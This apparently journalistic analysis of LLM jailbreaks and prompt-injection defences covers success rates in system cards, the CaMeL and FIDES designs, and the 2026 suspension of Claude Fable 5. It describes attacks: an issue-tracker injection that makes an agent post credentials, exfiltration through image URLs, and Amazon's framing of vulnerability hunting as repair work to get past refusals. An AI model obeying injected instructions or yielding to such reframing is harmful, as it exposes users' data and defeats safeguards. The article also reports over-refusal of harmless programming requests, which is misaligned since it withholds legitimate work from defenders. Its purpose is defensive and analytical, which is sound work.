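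The increase is large, but it was measured on two systems and in one of the most heavily defended subjects. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies compared five hours for a biological misuse jailbreak with 10 minutes for one that produced other harmful content. Open-weight systems were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, though some recent closed systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The institute attributes this variation to differences in how much effort suppliers put into building and testing safeguards, and in where they choose to use the best ones.

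Its experts also counted a jailbreak as successful if the model answered about as accurately as an unguarded one. They did not test whether a novice could then carry out the instructions, and they expect a novice would need far longer to find such a jailbreak.

### The rates in system cards

Suppliers publish test results for each new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes a prompt-injection benchmark that, according to TechFeed, Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had become too good to be distinguished by their scores, so its rates can't be compared with the 4.7% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on one attempt.

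A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. The chart that Schneier reproduced also gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
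| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and GPT-5.5 had not, yet the two models did almost equally badly on the benchmark. The benchmark covers only instructions hidden in outside material, whereas OpenAI's 0.05% figure was for direct attacks, and OpenAI's own tests had also found GPT-5.6 Sol weaker against hidden instructions. Even so, the result suggests that much of what the model learned from GPT-Red did not carry over to attacks from another source. Anthropic helped to design the benchmark, and its models did best on it.

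The benchmark also uses a fixed collection of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues warn about. Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.5% on that collection. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. When Anthropic had professional attackers target the model in a browser, the rate was about 31% before safeguards. The scenarios also differed, so the attackers' skill can't explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only the lowest number would have badly underestimated the risk.

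Safeguards help more in some settings than in others. When Claude Opus 4.6 operates a computer, VentureBeat reports that an attacker has a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts with safeguards on, and 78.6% without them. Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is an advance, though outsiders have had little time so far to test that result.

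### Broken every time, but at a higher price

People disagree about whether these results show that the defences work. Some say they don't, because testers have broken every system they have seriously attacked. Others say they do, because breaking the best systems now takes much more effort.

The two readings are compatible because they use different meanings of "secure". Someone who needs a guarantee that no attack exists should take the first, because the tests don't provide one. Someone who wants to deter most attackers should consider how much effort an attack takes, which has clearly risen for the best-defended systems. An attacker who once needed a few minutes and a search engine may now need days of skilled work. In Anthropic's tests, universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

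Seven hours of an expert's time would cost perhaps a thousand pounds, which is trivial for a government or a criminal gang, and only the first attacker has to pay it. Once an expert posts a universal jailbreak online, anyone can use it for free until the supplier blocks it. How quickly the supplier finds and blocks new methods therefore matters as much as how long they took to discover. With prompt injection, the attacker often has to tailor the text to a particular agent and task, but the attacks that worked across models in Gray Swan's competition show that this isn't always much work.

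The increase in the effort needed to attack a model is also uneven. It is best documented for biological weapons and for a few suppliers' newest closed models. A company that runs an older or open-weight model benefits little.

### Does growing ability help the defender or the attacker?

There is little sign so far that more capable models are harder to fool. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition and found R² = 0.097, which means that ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between ability and attackers' success in the later competition, which also works out at about a tenth of the variation and, with only 13 models, could easily be chance. Within the Claude family, attackers succeeded less often against the larger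 models, at 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. But they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, although those two models had similar science scores.

Greater ability can even help an attacker directly. If a model understands an obscure language or code that its guarding classifier, which uses less compute, does not, the attacker can converse with the model undetected. Ball and colleagues proved that such a gap can defeat this defence for some models, and the institute describes it as a practical risk. Probes that read the model's own activations are a promising defence because they draw on whatever the model has understood.

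Attackers and defenders can also both use stronger models. In late 2025, human attackers still beat automated search in tests by Nasr and colleagues. By July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red beat people by 84% to 13%. The tests were different, and OpenAI ran the later one itself, but the results are consistent with its expectation that its automated attackers will improve as its models do. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use the harmful skills it has learned, but others will be able to build something similar as training costs fall.

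For now, a large supplier is better placed than most attackers. It can see its model's private reasoning, spend more on computing than almost any attacker, and repair a weakness for every user at once. But attackers can study each defence after its release, and one success may be enough. A supplier that keeps testing and retraining therefore has a reasonable chance of staying ahead of most attackers. Anyone who stops updating has a much smaller chance, because a model that is safe against current attackers will later face stronger ones.

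The same fall in costs limits what safeguards can do about misuse in general. Once a dangerous ability exists in a few well-guarded models, other developers can reproduce it more cheaply each year, and some won't guard it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore sees good safeguards on the leading models partly as a way to give governments and others time to prepare before the ability is widely available.

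## Building a safe system around a model that can be fooled

Even with training and screening, developers can assume that hostile text will sometimes control the model, and design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can do little harm. This approach is the main reply to the claim that nobody can ever secure an LLM. It applies mostly to prompt injection, because an injected instruction usually needs the agent's tools to do damage. Ordinary software can control those tools, and it applies the same rules however an attacker words the text.

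### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explained that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send data out. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a company's issue tracker, where staff record faults and requests. The tracker automatically copied in support requests from the public, and an attacker submitted one containing instructions for any AI agent that read it. Those instructions could lead an employee's agent to look for access credentials and post them in a public comment.

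To steal data this way, the attacker's instruction has to reach the model, the model has to reach the data, and the data have to reach the attacker. An agent that never reads strangers' text won't receive the attacker's instruction, and an agent without access to private data has nothing to leak. If the agent can't send anything out, the attacker won't receive the data, even if the agent collects every secret on the computer. Blocking any of these steps prevents the theft without relying on the model to refuse anything, so, as with a parameterised query, extra attempts don't help the attacker.

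It only works if the developer really has removed one of the three, and it is easy to overlook ways for data to leave the system. For example, when an agent loads an image from a web address, the address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, such as one that reads email and another that fetches web pages.

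Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a similar rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete files rather than steal them, because it restricts changing things as well as sending data out.

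Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. If it ignores strangers, it can't answer a new customer, and it still isn't quite safe, since a trusted friend may forward a stranger's text. Developers can reduce the loss by splitting up the work. *Agentic AI and Security* suggests that a programmer use one session to examine the code and write down what needs researching, and a separate session, with only web access, to look for answers. The programmer reads the notes before they pass from one session to the other.

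### How CaMeL works

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so a single email from a stranger can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. A more precise method is to keep track of each piece of data. The best-known example is CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models, an idea that Willison had proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

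1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program that carries out the request by calling tools, in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It stores the results under names such as "notes", and the privileged model never sees what they contain.
3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a "quarantined" model. This model reads the text but has no tools, and it must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
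4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting. His address and the document's name are in the meeting notes." The privileged model might write this program:

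```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(document, to=address)
```

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model finds the right name and address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so it checks whether the policy lists that address as a trusted recipient. It sends the document if the address is listed and otherwise asks the user first.

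Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox. The privileged model never reads the line. The quarantined model does and may be completely fooled, but the mailbox isn't forwarded, because that model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards it.

A subtler attacker could plant a line that makes the quarantined model give the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then run exactly as written and send the document to the wrong person. Willison's original two-model design had this flaw, as the CaMeL paper pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter stops the program before it sends the document, because the attacker's address isn't on the list of trusted recipients. But it would also stop if the address were Bob's and simply new to the system. The user sees the same question in both cases and has to notice when the address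 is wrong.

The attacker could also change the name of the document. Bob would then receive the wrong file, unless the policy bars him from reading it. CaMeL fixes which actions the agent can take and in what order, but hostile text can still affect the values used in those actions.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof by Pant and colleagues, which exempts systems of this kind.

### What the protection costs

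Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel work with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The protected agent therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the unprotected one. No injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded.

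CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median task it uses 2.82 times the normal number of input tokens and 2.73 times the normal number of output tokens. The same paper reports that an LLM-based filter achieved similar or better security on AgentDojo with far fewer input tokens. This result reflects the benchmark more than CaMeL, because a filter can do very well against a fixed set of attacks and then fail when attackers adapt to it, as Nasr and colleagues showed. In CaMeL, the model that plans the actions never reads the injection, so attackers can't reach that model by rewording it.

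The design can also help with privacy. Finding an address in an email is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the larger model then sees the user's request but not the emails.

### Six simpler designs

Many products don't need an assistant that can attempt any task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for agents with narrower jobs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

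| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
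| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text by name, without reading it | Corrupt the stored text, such as a drafted reply |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the steps before the deletion |

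CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", with the policy check added. Context minimisation deals with hostile text from the user. For instance, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database search, and the software then removes the message so it can't influence how the model presents the price.

The right design depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files. If it commits in advance to using only the "find" and "move" commands, a hostile file could still get it to find confidential documents and move them to a public drive. If a separate model instead reads each file and answers only whether it is a tax document, a hostile file can at worst end up in the wrong folder. The same design would help David C's recruiter. An applicant who hid text in a CV could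 still raise their own score, but not lower anyone else's.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. Each of their designs offers stronger protection by preventing the agent from doing some kinds of task.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

A fixed plan suits a task whose steps are known at the start. FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, allows the agent to plan one step at a time. Every piece of data carries a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read document x, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read document y, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both:

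readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A text counts as untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary software can then enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action, and it may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The first rule would severely limit a basic agent. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, to be sent to a manager. Once the agent reads the emails, untrusted text influences everything it does next, so it can't send even an honest summary. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails under a name that the main model can use without seeing the contents. A model without tools writes the summary, and the main model passes it on, also by name. The decision to write to the manager then comes only from the user's request, so the policy can require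 a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

Sometimes the agent has to know what the text contains before it can choose its next step. FIDES can then have the model that has no tools answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, so a policy can accept it where it would reject free text. An attacker could still cause a financial loss, though, if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

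With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed an average of 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning first. When policy checks were switched off, FIDES's extra components reduced the number of tasks completed by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded.

Its labels don't catch every leak. Suppose an agent writes to Ann if a confidential report is favourable and to Bob if it isn't. Anyone who sees which of them got a message learns the report's conclusion, even if the message contains nothing from the report. To prevent such leaks, Costa and colleagues would have to forbid almost every visible action after the agent has read something secret, which they consider too restrictive. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their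 own system.

### Agents that operate a screen

A command such as "send_email" has a clear meaning, so a policy can restrict who receives the email. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, it clicks at a position, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a hostile website. The agent also normally has to look at the screen before each step, which would expose its planning to everything shown there.

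In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the trusted model write a complete plan before any model processed the screen, with branches for whatever the agent might find. A separate model then processed the screen and answered the plan's questions, such as whether a login page was open. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

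The protected agent reportedly kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts and 31 with only one. The loss is far larger than on AgentDojo. Token use rose 1.88-fold with the CaMeL design and 29.6-fold with a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step.

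Attackers could no longer add actions to the plan, but they could still affect which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement that looked like a routine website notice could get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried two ways of double-checking the screen-reading model's output, and attacks got past both. The researchers had left out CaMeL's policy checks because these are hard to apply to clicks.

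Most encouragingly, performance depended mainly on how well the trusted model could plan, and much less on which model read the screen. Better planners could therefore make restricted agents more useful without weakening the security guarantee. The larger gain that FIDES made with o1 also supports this. As LLMs improve, agents may lose less usefulness to security restrictions, even if the models themselves become no harder to fool.

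### Attackers who know the design

Narisetty and colleagues, who work at LaunchSafe, a company developing security tools for agents, warn that researchers have mostly tested these systems on fixed collections of attacks. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use for each task. An LLM writes the restrictions and may loosen them as the task proceeds, but ordinary software enforces them. In its developers' own tests, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared standard attacks with one designed to mislead the LLM that writes the restrictions.

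| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, possibly because its milder wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. The result is encouraging but comes from one weak model and one handwritten attack, in a paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed. With the defense in place, the agent also completed far fewer of the user's tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

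Progent's rules check the name and contents of a tool call but not where the contents came from, so an attack that uses only permitted actions could still succeed. *PACE* (October 2026) also controls an agent's permissions, but it takes into account where the agent's data came from.

In CaMeL, the model that makes the plan never sees hostile text, so the text can't rewrite the plan. That is a stronger argument for its security than any benchmark result, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in the interpreter, wrong labels, gaps in a policy or indirect leaks. Testing by determined attackers is still worthwhile because it could expose these flaws.

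### What the guarantees leave out

Controlling a model's actions does not protect a person who believes false information in its summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from its scope.

Jailbreaks also fall outside the guarantee. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted, so if the user is the attacker, the system carries out the attacker's plan. It may still stop that user from reading somebody else's files, but it doesn't check whether an answer about poisons is dangerous, which is left to refusal training and classifiers. An honest user can also introduce an attack by pasting in a stranger's text, which the system then treats as trusted.

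The protection is only as good as the policies people write. A rule that allows email only to people inside the company prevents secrets from leaving, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a colleague to approve a fraudulent payment. Labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he still doesn't fully understand Amazon's system for setting permissions in its cloud, and most users know much less than he does.

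Policies that are too strict cause a different problem, because people who are asked to approve every step start to agree without reading. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even careful users can miss an attack, because a drafted email may contain stolen data in invisible characters.

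The hardest cases are tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" is manageable, since the agent needs only a yes or no, a date and a time. "Do the tasks that are due today in my to-do app" is much harder, because the text of each task determines which tools the agent needs. If other people can add tasks to the list, the system can't use labels to determine which of their instructions the user would want it to follow. It can refuse, ask the user or take the risk of following them. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

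### Which systems this can secure

These methods secure the system around the model but leave the model as easy to fool as before. They work best when a developer can list the useful actions in advance, knows which data to trust and can keep outside text away from the planning, as with a customer-service bot that picks from ten fixed actions. Injected text cannot trigger some harmful actions in such products, so the claim that nobody can secure an LLM against prompt injection is wrong in the sense that matters to a buyer. The claim is much closer to the truth for a general assistant that can access everything its user can, at least with current methods.

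Suppliers have already adopted some of the simpler measures. They have closed off the routes by which data escaped from their products and begun to isolate agents from the rest of the computer. *Agentic AI and Security* reports that in 2025 Anthropic added such isolation to Claude Code, its programming agent, and provided a ready-made set-up in which the agent can contact only approved websites. Microsoft's Playwright tool can give an agent a separate browser with none of the user's logins.

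But firms were also releasing powerful new tools with the whole trifecta built in, as The Economist complained in September 2025 in the article that Willison quotes. A browser agent that uses its owner's accounts is the clearest example, since it reads strangers' pages, can see private data and communicates with a website every time it loads a page. Isolating it from those accounts would make it much safer, but it could no longer book the owner's flights or answer their mail.

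## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Suppliers rely on refusal training and classifiers to prevent jailbreaks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around these safeguards in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Within a day, the US government had imposed export controls and Anthropic had withdrawn the model from every customer. Some people took the episode as proof that companies should not sell a model that nobody can fully secure.

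### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had started the programme in April, when it judged an earlier Mythos model too risky for general release. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch.

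SC Media reports that the UK AI Security Institute had already jailbroken the launch version. Within a few hours, its testers could get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, they could also get it to take several malicious steps as an agent, though not to complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the time taken didn't measure how strong the safeguards were.

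On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, without explaining the threat.

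In a formal order that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either version. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### What the Amazon researchers found

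An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that the company doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. Most of what outsiders know about the research comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the researchers' paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the technique easy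 but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She doesn't consider the technique a bypass, because she thinks defenders need this kind of help.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tested other models, and several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, had also found the vulnerabilities. Every model in the test could write the exploit code too, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

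Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it had an interest in showing that the finding was minor. More than 100 security experts and executives backed its position in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper. She believed she was the only outside expert who had.

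Even if Anthropic's tests were accurate, they did not settle whether the jailbreak technique could get Fable 5 to discover a flaw that no other model can find, which was the ability the safeguards most needed to protect. The tests used known and planted vulnerabilities, which can show that a safeguard failed but are a poor way to test for that rarer ability.

### What the government objected to

Officials did not publish the order at the time, but Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a copy. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to CyberScoop, the reported reasoning was that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too.

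WIRED reported that the White House had asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the vulnerabilities, and that the agency believed it was possible to strip away Fable 5's guardrails. If the NSA meant all of them, its finding was much more serious than Amazon's. But this belief is weaker evidence than a working jailbreak, and outsiders would need the agency's results to judge it.

There is less support for the claim that the White House demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said that one way to end the dispute was to make sure nobody could jailbreak the models, but added that this might be impossible. The Decoder was critical, but it wrote only that talks would be tough if the government insisted on "unhackable" models. Neither article quotes an official making the demand.

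The officials' complaints differed. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway, which is true of every supplier of a leading LLM. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A supplier could meet that demand without a perfect model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

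Officials also accused Anthropic of releasing the model without honouring an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government vetting of powerful models. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Relations were already bad. The administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A couple of weeks before the suspension, the administration had also threatened export controls because a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic's side said the company had withdrawn that access without being threatened. The jailbreak triggered the order behind the suspension, but was probably not the only reason for it.

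The order's legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for his criteria, the technical evidence and any proof that other models lacked the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

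### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed only certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies disliked this case-by-case treatment and were pressing for a formal review process.

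Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions on 30 June. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), referred to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will handle new ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026)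 says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic had not claimed that it did.

The fix made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports user complaints, even before the change, that the model was too restrictive. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 about jailbreaks while researching his article, the classifier sent his request to the older model.

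Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the extra refusals made the model less useful to defenders, as she had predicted.

Anthropic never promised that the repaired model would be unbreakable. On 12 June it wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider", and that testers would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. On 30 June it called full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, a stronger claim because it isn't limited to current methods. The company benefits if people believe this, since it makes a jailbreak look less like negligence. The government nevertheless lifted the controls that same day, accepting safeguards that somebody might still bypass.

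### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because they had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) that it was developing with partners in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

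An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The table applies the axes to Amazon's finding.

| Axis | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Even experts can do much more than with existing tools | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Some, since it worked on several vulnerabilities |
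| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | Mixed: a simple request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | High, at least after the press described it |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, the lowest level, however easy or widely known the technique is. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that led to a worldwide shutdown would get this rating. An assessor may raise a provisional level but never lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that no fix is likely soon, and someone who accepted Moussouris's view of the technique might have used that reason to argue for a higher level.

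The rating depends heavily on the comparison with other models. If a tester had used the same technique to find a serious vulnerability that only Fable 5 could detect, the capability gain would no longer be zero, and the technique's simplicity and public availability would also count against the model.

Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block also makes the case less clear-cut than a zero suggests. Anthropic classes fixing known vulnerabilities as harmless and developing exploits as high-risk, but code that demonstrates a vulnerability can serve either purpose. A defender runs it to check that a repair has worked, while an attacker can run it against an unrepaired system.

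The comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating is a sensible measure of how much one jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, but a poor measure of the total danger. Once several suppliers have released models with the same skill, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little, even though attackers as a group can do more than before.

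Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot can do far less harm than the same jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber also objects to suppliers controlling the scale that rates their own products, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article warns against relying too much on any single score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once set repair deadlines by the standard severity score for software flaws, but stopped because the score doesn't reflect whether anybody is exploiting the flaw.

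*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes a similar test for the government to use. The test covers how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the unlocked material is, how many people could reproduce the method, and "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or throughout a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 was limited in depth. Under CNAS's proposal, CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other suppliers' models. This would have independently tested Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same.

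### Does imperfect security justify a ban?

The argument for keeping Fable 5 off the market is that Anthropic cannot fully secure it. That is a sufficient reason only if any chance of a jailbreak is too great a risk. People don't apply that standard to operating systems or web browsers, which always have some undiscovered vulnerabilities.

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how likely a jailbreak is and on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Roughly,

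extra expected harm = P × (H₁ − H₀),

where P is the probability that attackers unlock the dangerous skill, H₁ is the harm they would then do and H₀ is the harm they would do without it. If other models already offer the same help, H₁ is close to H₀, and even a certain jailbreak does little extra damage. This is essentially how Anthropic defended itself over Amazon's finding. If the skill is rare and could disable a power grid, the difference is so large that a small P may be too much.

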